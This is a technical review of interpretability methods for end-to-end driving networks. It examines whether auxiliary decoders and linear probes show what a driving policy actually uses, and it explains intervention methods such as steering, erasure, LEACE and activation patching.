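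## Does a decoder trained together with the policy show what the policy relies on?

MILE's map decoder and its policy read the same latent state, and nothing passes from the map to the policy. Many driving networks have auxiliary heads in this parallel arrangement. In a serial arrangement, the decoded output goes on to the planner, or to a safety check that can overrule the planner. With features *h*, decoded output *y* and action *a*, the difference is:

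parallel: *y* = *l*(*h*), *a* = π(*h*)

serial: *y* = *l*(*h*), *a* = π(*h*, *y*)

The same experiment therefore means different things in the two arrangements.

| Experiment | Parallel head | Serial head |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the head off while the car drives | The action cannot change | A change shows that the planner uses the output |
| Edit one decoded fact, such as the colour of a light | The action cannot change | A change shows that the planner uses that fact |
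| Train a new network without the head | Measures how much the labels helped training | Mixes help in training with use while driving |

### A map decoded beside the policy

Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an early driving agent with a map decoder that runs in parallel with the policy. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning in a CARLA town with 100 other vehicles. It compresses small camera and lidar images into a latent state of 288 numbers. Decoders use this state to rebuild the sensor images and to draw a bird's-eye map of the road, the planned route, other road users and the car itself. The policy, a small network with two hidden layers, reads the same state.

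The training objective has two parts. One trains the latent state to support the decoders and to make the next state predictable. The other trains the policy to earn rewards for speed while avoiding collisions, lane departures and sharp steering. The driving reward appears only in the second part, so training on the map labels puts map information into the latent state whether or not the policy uses it.

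Chen and colleagues also trained a version without map labels. Its learning curve, like the full agent's, was far above those of four standard reinforcement-learning methods, which barely learned to drive. A policy can therefore learn to drive from a latent state trained without a map decoder. The standard methods had no decoders, so learning to reconstruct the sensor images may have provided much of the advantage over them.

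The accuracy figure for the maps is also hard to interpret, because an average over all pixels can stay low even when the map omits the one vehicle that matters. Over 10,000 frames, the average difference between decoded and true pixels was 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Chen and colleagues describe as high accuracy. But if a car covers 40 of the map's 4,096 pixels, leaving it out completely would raise the error for that frame by at most 40/4,096, or about 0.01.

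In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the framework gives no insight into how the policy makes its decisions.

### A traffic-light classifier beside the steering

A traffic-light classifier has a narrower task than a map decoder, so its output is easier to compare with what the car does. In *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2021), Ishihara, Kanervisto and colleagues trained a network to copy CARLA's autopilot from one front camera, the car's speed and a navigation command. The network outputs steering, throttle and brake, along with three auxiliary predictions: a label for every pixel, a depth map, and the state of the traffic light facing the car (red, yellow, green or none). All the outputs are trained together on 372,000 frames.

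Ishihara and colleagues suggest that an operator can debug the model from these predictions. However, the driving branch does not receive the classifier's answer, and the two have separate attention modules, which emphasise different parts of the encoder's final features. The classifier can therefore correctly output "red" while the driving branch fails to respond to the light, or misclassify the light while the driving branch responds correctly.

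The table compares three networks that Ishihara and colleagues trained on the same data. The network without scene heads still has a head that predicts the car's speed. All figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | No scene heads | Scene heads | Scene heads and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trips, new town, empty roads | 57 ± 11 | 76 ± 11 | 90 ± 12 |
| Successful trips, new town, regular traffic | 44 ± 11 | 62 ± 13 | 69 ± 11 |
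| Successful trips, new town, dense traffic | 17 ± 8 | 23 ± 5 | 37 ± 9 |
| Red lights run, training town, new weather, regular traffic | 3.3 ± 1.1 | 1.2 ± 1.1 | 1.9 ± 1.4 |
| Red lights run, new town, straight routes | 8.3 ± 4.5 | 10.3 ± 3.5 | 5.4 ± 4.5 |

The scene heads clearly helped the car complete trips in a new town, but trip completion is weak evidence about traffic lights, because running a red light did not end a trip. Red-light violations fell in the training town under new weather, but rose slightly on straight routes in the new town, by less than the variation between runs. The researchers added all three heads at once, so even the improvement in the training town may have come from the depth map or the pixel labels.

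Better driving is weak evidence of use because the heads and the policy share an encoder. At each training step, the encoder's weights θ change in proportion to

−(∇L_control + λ∇L_light + …),

where each ∇L is the direction in which one task's error grows fastest, and λ sets the weight of the light task. The light term may improve early filters that detect edges and small bright objects. The driving branch can use those filters to follow the lane while giving zero weight to the features that encode the light's colour. The light labels would then have made the car drive better, even though it still ignored traffic lights.

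Ishihara and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most influence an output. The maps for the driving commands highlight the centre line, the edge of the road and the vehicle ahead. The maps for the light classifier highlight the traffic light, although in the network with attention they miss the red lamp. Because the two kinds of map highlight different things, a saliency map for the classifier should not be used to explain the steering. The maps cover only a few randomly chosen images, however, so they can't show that the driving branch ignores lights.

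### Heads that engineers can switch off

*PARA-Drive*, by Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), arranges its perception, prediction and planning modules in parallel and trains them together on shared BEV features. Because no module depends on another's output, engineers can switch off perception and prediction to save computing time. Weng and colleagues report that the design runs nearly three times as fast without losing interpretability or safety.

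As with MILE, switching off the map decoder doesn't change the planned path. The planner may still use the shared features that the decoder reads. Switching off the decoder can't test this because it leaves those features unchanged.

Published scores are mixed evidence on whether a planner needs the decoded outputs. UniAD connects its perception, prediction and planning modules in a chain, which the later PARA-Drive removes. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists nuScenes results for both. PARA-Drive had a lower average position error than UniAD (0.48 metres against 0.69), but its planned paths collided with something more often (0.25% of cases against 0.12%). The two designs also differ in other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of removing the chain.

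*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) cites PARA-Drive as evidence that planning depends more on some modules than on others, and that removing selected modules can preserve closed-loop performance. *DriveTransformer* (2025) points out that PARA-Drive's experiments were only open-loop, so they can't support a claim about closed-loop driving.

### Feeding traffic lights into the planner

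Zhang and colleagues' module is an auxiliary head whose output also goes to the planner. It recognises 13 categories of lights and signs, including separate ones for red, yellow and green lights. In one experiment they added it to LTF, a planner that predicts a trajectory directly from camera images. In LTF, the module produces a bird's-eye-view (BEV) heat map of lights and signs. The network shrinks this map by keeping the strongest value in each region, because a light fills so few cells that averaging would almost erase it. It then joins the result to its other BEV features and predicts the trajectory from both.

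NAVSIM, the benchmark for this experiment, has no position labels for lights and signs, so Zhang and colleagues generated them with a detector trained on another dataset. On 100 NAVSIM frames they labelled by hand, the detector found 91.5% of 1,126 lights and signs, and 91.8% of its detections were correct.

The module raised LTF's score on a difficult NAVSIM test from 25.1 to 28.9 out of 100. The test scores each plan on a recorded scene and then on synthetic views of situations the car might reach next. The table also gives the share of these synthetic cases in which the plan obeyed traffic lights.

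| Version of LTF | Overall score | Traffic-light compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.1 | 98.0 |
| With a head that estimates depth | 27.7 | 98.6 |
| With the module, trained on lights only | 26.7 | 98.6 |
| With the module, trained on lights and signs | 28.9 | 98.9 |

To test whether the gain came from extra training signals in general, Zhang and colleagues trained a version that learned where lights and signs were but not what they meant. It scored 26.2, and they conclude that the meaning of the lights and signs is critical for planning.

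The results for the depth head cast doubt on that conclusion. The depth head learns nothing about the colour of a light, yet it raised traffic-light compliance as much as training on lights did, and raised the overall score more. Much of the module's benefit could therefore come from better general features. The differences in compliance are also less than one percentage point, and the tables have no error bars.

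Interventions on the trained planner give better evidence. Zhang and colleagues corrupted the module's output during testing by shifting the estimated distances, deleting detections and adding false ones. The score fell gradually as the corruption increased, so the planner uses the module's output. They present this as a test of robustness, because the score always stayed above that of the original LTF. But if the score remained higher even with every detection deleted, the remaining gain would have to come from training rather than the decoded signals.

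Deleting a detection removes both the light's position and its colour. To test whether the planner uses colour, researchers would need to change only the category, for example from green to red.

### Does the planner use a yellow light?

Yellow lights are a useful test because the right response depends on the car's speed and distance from the junction. Zhang and colleagues selected the nuScenes scenes with yellow lights and compared another planner, VAD, with a version of it that added their module and a description of how lanes and signals connect. The average position error three seconds ahead was 1.25 metres for VAD and 0.98 metres for the extended version, and neither version's planned paths led to a collision. Zhang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the module can use yellow as a distinct cue.

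The extended version also reduced the error on the whole validation set by 14%, from 1.05 to 0.90 metres, compared with 22% on the yellow-light scenes. The larger gain there could come from the colour, but yellow-light scenes are also at junctions, where a description of the lanes should help most. Repeating the comparison at green and red lights would help to separate these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset contains few yellow lights and that their module doesn't track when a light changed. The test is also open-loop, so it measures agreement with what one driver did. A more direct test would relabel the yellow light as green in the module's output and check whether the planned path gets longer.

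Their closed-loop results don't settle the question either. In CARLA, the extended VAD raised its driving score from 42.3 to 56.4, but it had both the module and the lane description, so the gain can't be attributed to the module alone. DriveTransformer had already learned from labels for lights and signs, so it added only the lane description, and its score rose from 63.5 to 68.3.

### Removing one fact at a time

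Li, Li and colleagues at Baidu (2024) made the relevant intervention in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their planner received BEV features from cameras and lidar, along with separate inputs for the road map, obstacles, traffic lights, stop signs, speed and route. In a complete system, auxiliary heads would predict the facts about the road, but here the simulator supplied the true values, so decoding errors could not affect the result.

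The researchers then set one input at a time to zero. The scores match those on the study's CARLA routes, which are only 70 metres long.

| Input removed | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 99.3% |
| Traffic lights | 49.7 | 81.6% |
| BEV features | 51.7 | 80.8% |
| Road map | 94.6 | 99.8% |
| Obstacle list | 94.9 | 98.4% |
| Stop signs | 94.9 | 99.3% |

This planner clearly relies on the traffic-light input. When Li and colleagues edited a green light to red, the car braked before the stop line. The lower score with a blank input is unlikely to be due to the blank being unfamiliar, because the researchers randomly hid inputs during training. But a planner that always receives the correct colour gains little from learning to detect it from the camera, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary camera network would depend on lights in the same way.

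The car must respond to obstacles to drive safely, but the obstacle list made almost no difference, and Li and colleagues call it insignificant for the final plan. This is probably because the BEV features contain the same information. When the researchers hid parts of those features, the car hit obstacles more often even though it still had the list. So a serial connection lets the planner use a decoded fact, but the planner may get that fact from another source.

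Sensitivity measures could easily mislead us about what the policy relies on. Li and colleagues calculated how strongly a small change in each input would affect the planned path, and found that the path was more sensitive to the obstacle list when an obstacle appeared ahead. Yet removing the list lowered the driving score by less than half a point. The list may influence the path slightly when an obstacle is ahead without being needed to avoid a crash.

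### Decoded facts as a safety check

Engineers can also place a decoder's output between the learned planner and the controls. InterFuser, a CARLA driving network introduced in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer*, uses its decoder's output to restrict the car's actions to a set considered safe.

A simple rule shows how such a check can work. Suppose the decoded map places a stationary vehicle *d* metres ahead, and the car can brake at *b* metres per second squared. To stop in time, its speed must not exceed

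*v* = √(2*bd*).

With *b* = 4, the limit is 12 m/s at 18 metres and 8 m/s at 8 metres. If a researcher edits the decoded distance from 18 to 8 metres, a car travelling at 12 m/s has to slow down. The decoded map therefore controls the car's speed, but only because engineers wrote the rule. The learned planner might have braked anyway, or might not have responded to the vehicle at all.

Researchers can record the planner's proposed action before the check changes it. If the check often has to change it when the decoded map is correct, the planner is failing to act on facts that the decoder can extract from the features.

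A check of this kind needs more than a correct label. Zhang and colleagues added a rule to VAD that stopped the car for any red light within 30 metres. VAD's position error three seconds ahead rose from 1.05 to 1.43 metres, because many of those lights applied to other lanes. The error was 1.07 metres when the rule was limited to lights for the car's own lane. The version with the learned module and lane description did better than either rule.

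Waymo's model also outputs objects for other software to check, so a correctly decoded object can affect what the car does. The system in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* only displays its lane lines, so they have no effect on the driving.

Li and colleagues describe LINGO, Wayve's language model for explaining driving in words, as a way to make an end-to-end system's reasoning more transparent. But a written explanation can have the same weakness as a decoded map. If one head writes "slowing for the red light" and another chooses the speed, the sentence could match the scene without giving the reason the car slowed.

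### Explaining a crash with a decoded map

Researchers have also proposed using auxiliary decoders to explain accidents. The title of the 2018 paper *Rethinking Self-Driving* includes the phrase "accident explanation ability", and Ishihara and colleagues used the paper's multi-task network as a baseline. Chen and colleagues give two examples from their own agent.

In one crash, the agent hit another vehicle at a junction, and the decoded map did not show that vehicle. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent had not recognised it, possibly because it was barely visible in the 64-by-64-pixel camera image. In the other crash, a vehicle was partly in the agent's lane, but the map showed it in its own lane. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent had rarely encountered a vehicle in that position during training.

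Both explanations are plausible, but a faulty map doesn't prove that the latent state was faulty. The decoder also learned from scenes in which nearly all vehicles kept to their lanes, so it may have drawn the vehicle in the usual place even though the latent state contained its true position. A linear probe for the vehicle's sideways position could help distinguish these cases. If the probe recovered the correct position from the same latent state, the error would be in the decoder, and the cause of the crash would still be unknown.

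Now suppose that the decoded map looks right and the car still crashes. An investigator can then infer that the features probably contained the obstacle, provided that the decoder does not draw obstacles in such places by habit. It becomes less likely that the car crashed because the encoder missed the obstacle, but several explanations remain:

- The policy may not have used the information about the obstacle.
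- It may have used the obstacle's current position but wrongly predicted where it would go.
- The map may have become correct too late. A car travelling at 8 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs two seconds and 8 metres to stop. If the obstacle first appears on the map 6 metres ahead, the map is accurate at the moment of impact but was no help in avoiding it.
- The map may contain an error that looks small but matters for driving. If 64 pixels cover 32 metres, an error of one pixel is half a metre, which can be the difference between passing a parked car and hitting it.

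The investigator should therefore examine the maps from several seconds before the crash and compare them with maps from close calls in which the car did brake. With a serial planner, the investigator can also replay the crash with the decoded facts corrected. If the car then stops in time, the decoding error was a cause of the crash. With a parallel head, correcting the map would not change how the car drives, so the investigator would have to change the features instead.

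## Can a network encode a fact about the road and still not act on it?

Researchers have found facts that a probe can read from a network but that barely affect its output. They have found such facts in language models, in models that answer questions about images, and in driving planners.

### Facts that the task never required

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) reports the experiment mentioned in Belinkov's review, in which a probe recovers a fact that the model never needed. The models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers trained some models only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that verb tense was useless for the task. They trained others on an equally large random sample in which tense varied. They then trained the same kind of small nonlinear probe on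 the features of both groups.

In one type of network, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. Guessing would score 50%. Across four types of network and three properties (tense, and whether the subject or the object was singular or plural), removing the need for a property never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than three points. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the key words in its test sentences did not appear in its training sentences.

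Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same type of network. Even then, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the training data had required tense.

In a simpler experiment, the model had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. Its presence was unrelated to the right answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units kept less information about the "c" but did the main task equally well.

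A driving researcher could run the same control by training one policy only on frames with green lights and another on all frames. If a probe read the light's colour equally well from both, its score would not be evidence that the second policy needed the colour.

### Images that differ in one fact

Theodoridis and colleagues compared what a probe can read from small vision-language models with the answers those models give to questions about images. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into features, a projector converts them into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model combines them with the question to produce an answer.

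The researchers tested three general-purpose models (Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL), two versions of a model trained for spatial tasks, and DriveFusionQA, which its developers tuned on driving scenes. None of them controlled a car in the study. The matched CARLA images differed in one of four kinds of fact:

- **Presence:** whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel is ahead.
- **Count:** how many pedestrians or barrels are ahead, from zero to four.
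- **Spatial relation:** which of a truck's indicators is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is on.
- **Orientation:** whether a pedestrian or a bicycle is heading left or right.

The researchers placed the object at distances from 5 to 50 metres and trained separate probes for each distance and layer. They tested the probes in a simulated town that was not in the training data.

An image produces too many features to store for every layer, so the researchers averaged them over the whole image. For spatial relation and orientation, they also tried averaging the left and right parts separately, because a single average erases the layout. In the language model, they also used the features of the last token, from which the model produces its answer.

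The table compares each model's answers with a probe on the last token in the final layer. The figures are percentages correct at 5 metres, or 10 metres for the pedestrian's side of the road. Guessing would score 20% for counts and 50% for everything else.

| Fact | Ovis2.5: answer / probe | InternVL3.5: answer / probe | DriveFusionQA: answer / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 99 / 100 | 87 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
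| Barrel present | 91 / 100 | 82 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Number of pedestrians | 87 / 89 | 76 / 85 | 83 / 82 |
| Number of barrels | 87 / 98 | 74 / 96 | 82 / 97 |
| Truck's indicator | 100 / 100 | 50 / 100 | 50 / 89 |
| Pedestrian's side of the road | 98 / 100 | 98 / 98 | 63 / 99 |
| Pedestrian's direction | 50 / 65 | 53 / 63 | 50 / 67 |
| Bicycle's direction | 49 / 84 | 50 / 79 | 50 / 79 |

Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a perceptual failure, the fact is not linearly encoded in the final layer, so the probe and the model both do badly. Failures on the pedestrian's direction are mostly of this kind. In a cognitive failure, the probe can read the fact but the model still answers wrongly. For example, InternVL3.5 did no better than chance on the truck's indicator, although a probe on the same features was almost always right.

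The second kind of failure is surprising because the model's output layer, like the probe, is linear. It scores each word in the vocabulary by taking a weighted sum of the last token's features. The probe's success shows that some weights give the right answer, but the output layer uses different ones.

However, the comparison favours the probe. The probe learned from 400 labelled images for each possible answer, while the model received only a question. A model that always answers "left" would score 50%, even if its features separated left from right perfectly. The researchers also found that in many cases the model gave some probability to words close in meaning to the possible answers, which could keep the right word from ranking first. A simple classifier trained on the scores of a few such words often closed most of the gap. The way the model chooses a word may therefore explain some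 of these failures, but it does not explain all of them.

### The effect of distance

Probes on the later layers of the vision encoder detected a pedestrian or barrel almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres, but less accurately at 30 to 50 metres. At 30 metres, a pedestrian occupied only 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image. Accuracy partly recovered in the language model, possibly because the question specifies what to detect. The loss was more severe for smaller details. At 20 metres or more, probes could barely read the bicycle's direction, and the encoder kept too little information for the language model to determine which indicator was on.

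These distances matter for driving. Detecting a pedestrian at 20 metres would be too late for a car that needs 28 metres to stop.

DriveFusionQA was tuned on driving scenes, but this did not solve either problem. Its features showed broadly the same pattern as the other models' features, and it did much worse than any other model in the study when asked which side of the road the pedestrian was on.

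The perceptual failures are more likely than the cognitive ones to carry over to driving models built on such networks. If the encoder discards information about a distant pedestrian, a trajectory head that receives only the encoder's output can't recover it. Higher resolution or further training of the encoder could help. The cognitive failures may not carry over, because a trajectory head doesn't have to choose a word and can learn its own weights from driving data. But driving data can also teach a planner to rely on something other than the image.

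### Planning from the car's own speed

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a planner that encoded a fact about the road and still did not act on it. "Ego status" means the car's own motion, including its speed, acceleration and turning. The researchers corrupted either the camera images or the speed input of a trained version of VAD, a planner that also detects objects and draws a map.

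The table shows results on nuScenes, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead. A curb collision means the planned path crosses the edge of the road. Higher detection and map scores are better.

| Input | Position error | Collisions | Curb collisions | Detection score | Map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Images with added rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 | 13.0 |
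| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Speed increased by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 | 47.0 |

Blank images destroyed the planner's detections and map but added only 9 centimetres to its position error. Halving the speed input left the detections and map intact but made the position error more than eight times as large. With the speed input set to 100 m/s, the planned position after three seconds was 306 metres from the recorded one. A car at that speed would travel 300 metres in that time, so the planner had apparently projected the car forward at the false speed.

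The blank-image result is better evidence than the wrong-speed result that the planner made little use of what the cameras showed of the road, because even a planner that uses its cameras well may plan the wrong distance if its speed input is wrong. VAD did make some use of the images, since blanking them raised collisions by about two-thirds and curb collisions by half.

This shortcut worked well on nuScenes because 73.9% of the data is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. A small network that received only ego status and a driving command had a position error of 0.35 metres, slightly lower than VAD's. Ego status can also reveal the human driver's decision. If the driver has already started braking for a red light, the planner can keep braking without using the light.

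This shortcut fails when the right action changes before the car's motion does. *DriveMA* (2026) shows three scenes in which a planner called RAP keeps a stationary car almost still at a green light. Chen and colleagues' survey describes the same problem. The scenes are selected examples from a paper promoting a rival planner, so they don't show how often this happens.

### What later benchmarks changed

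Later benchmarks made it harder to score well without using the cameras. The *NAVSIM* benchmark (2024) removes scenes where a car could score more than 80 out of 100 by keeping its speed and direction. This lowered that strategy's average score from 79 to 22 and raised the human drivers' score from 91 to 95. NAVSIM also simulates each plan for four seconds and scores its safety and progress, instead of measuring its distance from the recorded path.

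The shortcut is even clearer in closed-loop tests. AD-MLP, a network that receives only the car's status and past path, did very well on nuScenes. But *iPad* (2025) reports that AD-MLP successfully completed none of Bench2Drive's 220 short CARLA routes, each of which includes a dangerous situation.

Open-loop tests can also expose it if the scenes are varied enough. In *DriveE2E* (2025), AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error and the worst closed-loop driving. The paper attributes the difference from earlier results to its more varied driving, since most driving in nuScenes is fairly straight.

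These results show that a planner needs information about the road to do well on the newer benchmarks, but not which facts it uses. A planner could use its cameras to follow the lane and avoid other cars but still ignore traffic lights.

### Driving agents that write out their reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found a similar shortcut in driving agents built on vision-language models. They trained the agents on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan to describe the scene, explain what to do, and then output a trajectory. The agents received images, along with text giving the car's current state, past positions and route.

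The full agent scored 92.4 out of 100 in closed-loop tests, and an agent trained without images or written reasoning scored 92.5. An agent with images and reasoning but without the car's current state and history scored 81.3. Part of the reason may be that nuPlan's score omits traffic lights, so an agent without images loses no points for running a red light.

Song and colleagues also reversed the sideways part of the car's history, so that a move to the left appeared to be a move to the right, but did not change the images. In every output they inspected, the agent's written reasoning still matched the images, but its trajectory followed the false history. For example, it could explain why the car should turn left and then plan a right turn. The agent had extracted the correct fact from the images, but that fact did not control its plan.

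### Detecting an obstacle without stopping for it

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with driving tests in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, a study of Alpamayo-1.5. This NVIDIA model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and generates a 6.4-second trajectory. In the CARLA simulator, they created pairs of scenes that differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead.

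A linear probe on the visual features separated the two kinds of scene almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. Yet 58.1% of the planned trajectories ran into the obstacle. Some of these collisions were unavoidable, because a car or truck 8 metres ahead left too little room to stop.

In a closed-loop test, the researchers used simulations reconstructed from real drives and made the vehicle ahead stop. The model had to brake to avoid a collision in 24 scenes, and it hit the stopped vehicle in 13. It slowed by about 2 m/s compared with a run in which the other vehicle kept moving, but often this wasn't enough.

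The model could generate a safe stop. When Cercola and colleagues gave the trajectory generator the stopped vehicle's true position and pushed it towards plans that ended before that point, the collisions disappeared without any change to the network's weights.

Removing inputs one at a time on recorded drives showed what the model relied on instead. Without the car's recent motion, the planned forward movement changed roughly ten times as much as it did with the cameras blanked. The images mattered much more for sideways movement. As with VAD, the car's own motion largely determined how far ahead the model planned to go.

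Cercola and colleagues conclude that the model has the evidence it needs but does not connect it to braking. They acknowledge that the probe shows only that the information is available. Every obstacle in the CARLA scenes was stationary, so the probe could succeed by detecting that something was ahead, without detecting that it was stationary.

Their later results make this plausible. When they retrained their readouts on the reconstructed drives, the readouts distinguished vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. The model may therefore encode clearly that a car is ahead but encode poorly that it has stopped. In that case, some of the crashes would be perceptual failures, like the late forecasts that Jeon and colleagues found before collisions. Testing whether the model uses the facts it does encode would require changing its features directly.

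### Why unused facts stay in the features

Training on driving has little reason to remove a fact that the policy ignores. Suppose the first layer of the policy multiplies the features *h* by a matrix *U*. The error signal that reaches the features from the driving loss *L* is then

∂*L*/∂*h* = *U*ᵀ ∂*L*/∂(*Uh*).

The training signal from the driving loss is always a combination of the rows of *U*. If the colour of the light lies along a direction that *U* maps to zero, the loss gives no signal to strengthen or erase it. A probe can still read that direction because it has its own weights. The colour may still fade or become clearer by accident, because training on other facts changes the same encoder.

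General pretraining puts many such facts into the features before the network learns to drive. In Ravichander and colleagues' models, the pretrained word vectors already contained information about tense. In Xiao and colleagues' driving experiment, ImageNet pretraining alone made nearby vehicles fairly easy to read from the features.

A fact can also stay readable because it correlates with something the policy does use. A planner that relies on speed has to keep speed in its features, and a probe can then predict red lights from speed, as Xiao and colleagues' probe may have done. The same correlation also makes the light itself less useful to the planner.

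Training on auxiliary labels can also preserve facts in a network's features. VAD was trained this way, which helps explain why it detected objects well even though its planner made little use of the images. Li, Yu and colleagues also built a simpler planner that learned only from recorded trajectories. Without ego status, its bird's-eye-view features were most active in the area ahead of the car. With ego status, they were mostly active close around the car, and often behind it. The researchers conclude that this version had learned almost nothing useful from the images.

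They base this on a few example scenes and did not train a probe on either version. But if they are right, such a planner with added perception heads could produce accurate maps and detections but still plan mostly from the car's speed.

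## How can one test whether the policy uses what a probe reads?

Interventions on a running network can test whether the policy uses a fact that a probe reads. Most of the methods come from research on language models, and they can give both false negatives and false positives. Changing the probed features may have no effect even though the policy uses the colour of a traffic light, or may make the car brake even though the policy ignores the light.

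### Steering, erasure and patching

For steering, *h*′ = *h* + α*w*, researchers often take the direction *w* from the probe itself, for example its weights for "red". Adding these weights always raises the probe's score for red, because

*w*·*h*′ = *w*·*h* + α‖*w*‖².

A higher probe score after steering is therefore guaranteed by arithmetic. Only the effect on the rest of the network is informative.

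Erasure removes a direction instead. The simplest version projects the features so that the probe's score is zero on every frame:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*/‖*w*‖².

A newly trained probe may still find the fact along another direction, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeat the removal. They train a probe, remove its directions, train another on what remains, and stop when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the remaining features and measure how much worse it performs.

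*LEACE* (2023) does this in one step. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average feature vector is the same for every label. For a yes-or-no fact such as "the light is red", the formula can be written as

*h*′ = *h* − δ × [δᵀΣ⁺(*h* − μ)]/[δᵀΣ⁺δ].

Here δ is the average feature vector for red frames minus the average for other frames, μ is the average over all frames, and Σ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the features' covariance matrix. The fraction estimates how far a frame lies towards "red", and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. Of all the linear edits that hide the fact from linear probes, this one changes the features least on average.

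Patching copies features from one scene into another. Researchers run the network on scene A, store its features, and then insert them while the network processes scene B. They can replace everything, or only the part along a direction *v* of length 1:

*h*_B′ = *h*_B + (*v*·*h*_A − *v*·*h*_B)*v*.

The two scenes should differ only in the fact under test, as in Theodoridis and colleagues' matched CARLA images. The location of the patch also matters, because copying the whole query after the fourth block of Gagvani and colleagues' planner would copy the other scene's plan, whatever that plan was based on.

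### When the policy uses the fact but the test finds nothing

Suppose a network stores the traffic light's state twice, as *h*₁ and *h*₂. Both are 1 when the light is red and 0 otherwise. The policy brakes with a force equal to *h*₁, while the probe reads *h*₂. The table shows what each intervention does on a red-light frame.

| Intervention | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
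| Steer *h*₂ by −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Erase the probe's direction once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch *h*₂ from a green-light frame | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch both numbers from a green-light frame | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apply LEACE, with half of all frames red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Three of these tests suggest that the policy ignores the light, although the light is the only thing it brakes for. LEACE gives the right answer because it equalises each number's average across the classes, regardless of which number a probe reads. Repeated erasure would also work, because the second probe would find *h*₁.

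Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) described this problem in general form in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* and found signs of it in BERT, a language model. They split BERT's features into two halves and estimated how much information each contained about a word's place in the grammar of its sentence. The halves contained 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information) and the whole only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

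Their remedy is to hide a random subset of the features from the probe at each training step, so that it learns to read every copy of the information. Using such probes to edit the features, they found that a question-answering version of BERT did use grammar, though earlier edits with ordinary probes had found no sign of this. The drawback for driving is that a probe that learns to use every informative feature will also use those that merely correlate with the light, such as the car's speed.

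Erasure can also miss a fact because LEACE only equalises each feature's average across classes. If a feature is +1 or −1 equally often for red lights and always 0 for other lights, its average is 0 in both cases. LEACE would not change it, and a policy with a nonlinear layer could still tell whether a light is red from the feature's absolute value.

Later layers may also restore what researchers erase. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The same could happen in a driving planner that uses the image repeatedly. If researchers erased the light from the query after the second block of Gagvani and colleagues' planner, the two remaining blocks could add it back from the image tokens.

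### When the plan changes for another reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a tiny network in which patching gives a false positive. Put in driving terms, let *x* be 1 for a red light and 0 otherwise. The network stores (*x*, 0, *x*) and computes

braking = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

Only *h*₃ passes information about the light to the braking output. The output doesn't depend on *h*₁, and *h*₂ is dormant, which means it is 0 on every frame but would affect the braking if it changed.

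Now suppose a researcher patches from a red-light frame into a green-light frame along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, which is *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The red frame's features are (1, 0, 1) and the green frame's are (0, 0, 0), so the patched features are (½, ½, 0). The braking is 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, exactly as for a real red light. This happens because the difference in *h*₁ pushes *h*₂ to a value it never takes in normal driving, while *h*₃ stays at 0. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the network reads the light along *v*.

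Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in such a small network, which direction counts as the real one depends partly on the choice of axes. They therefore looked for the same effect in GPT-2, a language model, on sentences where it must predict which of two people receives something. They searched one layer for the direction that, when patched, most shifted the model's output toward the wrong name.

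Patching along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 47%. After the part of the direction with no connection to later layers was removed, patching cut the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the entire layer didn't weaken it at all. An effect that appears when patching one direction but not the whole layer is a warning sign.

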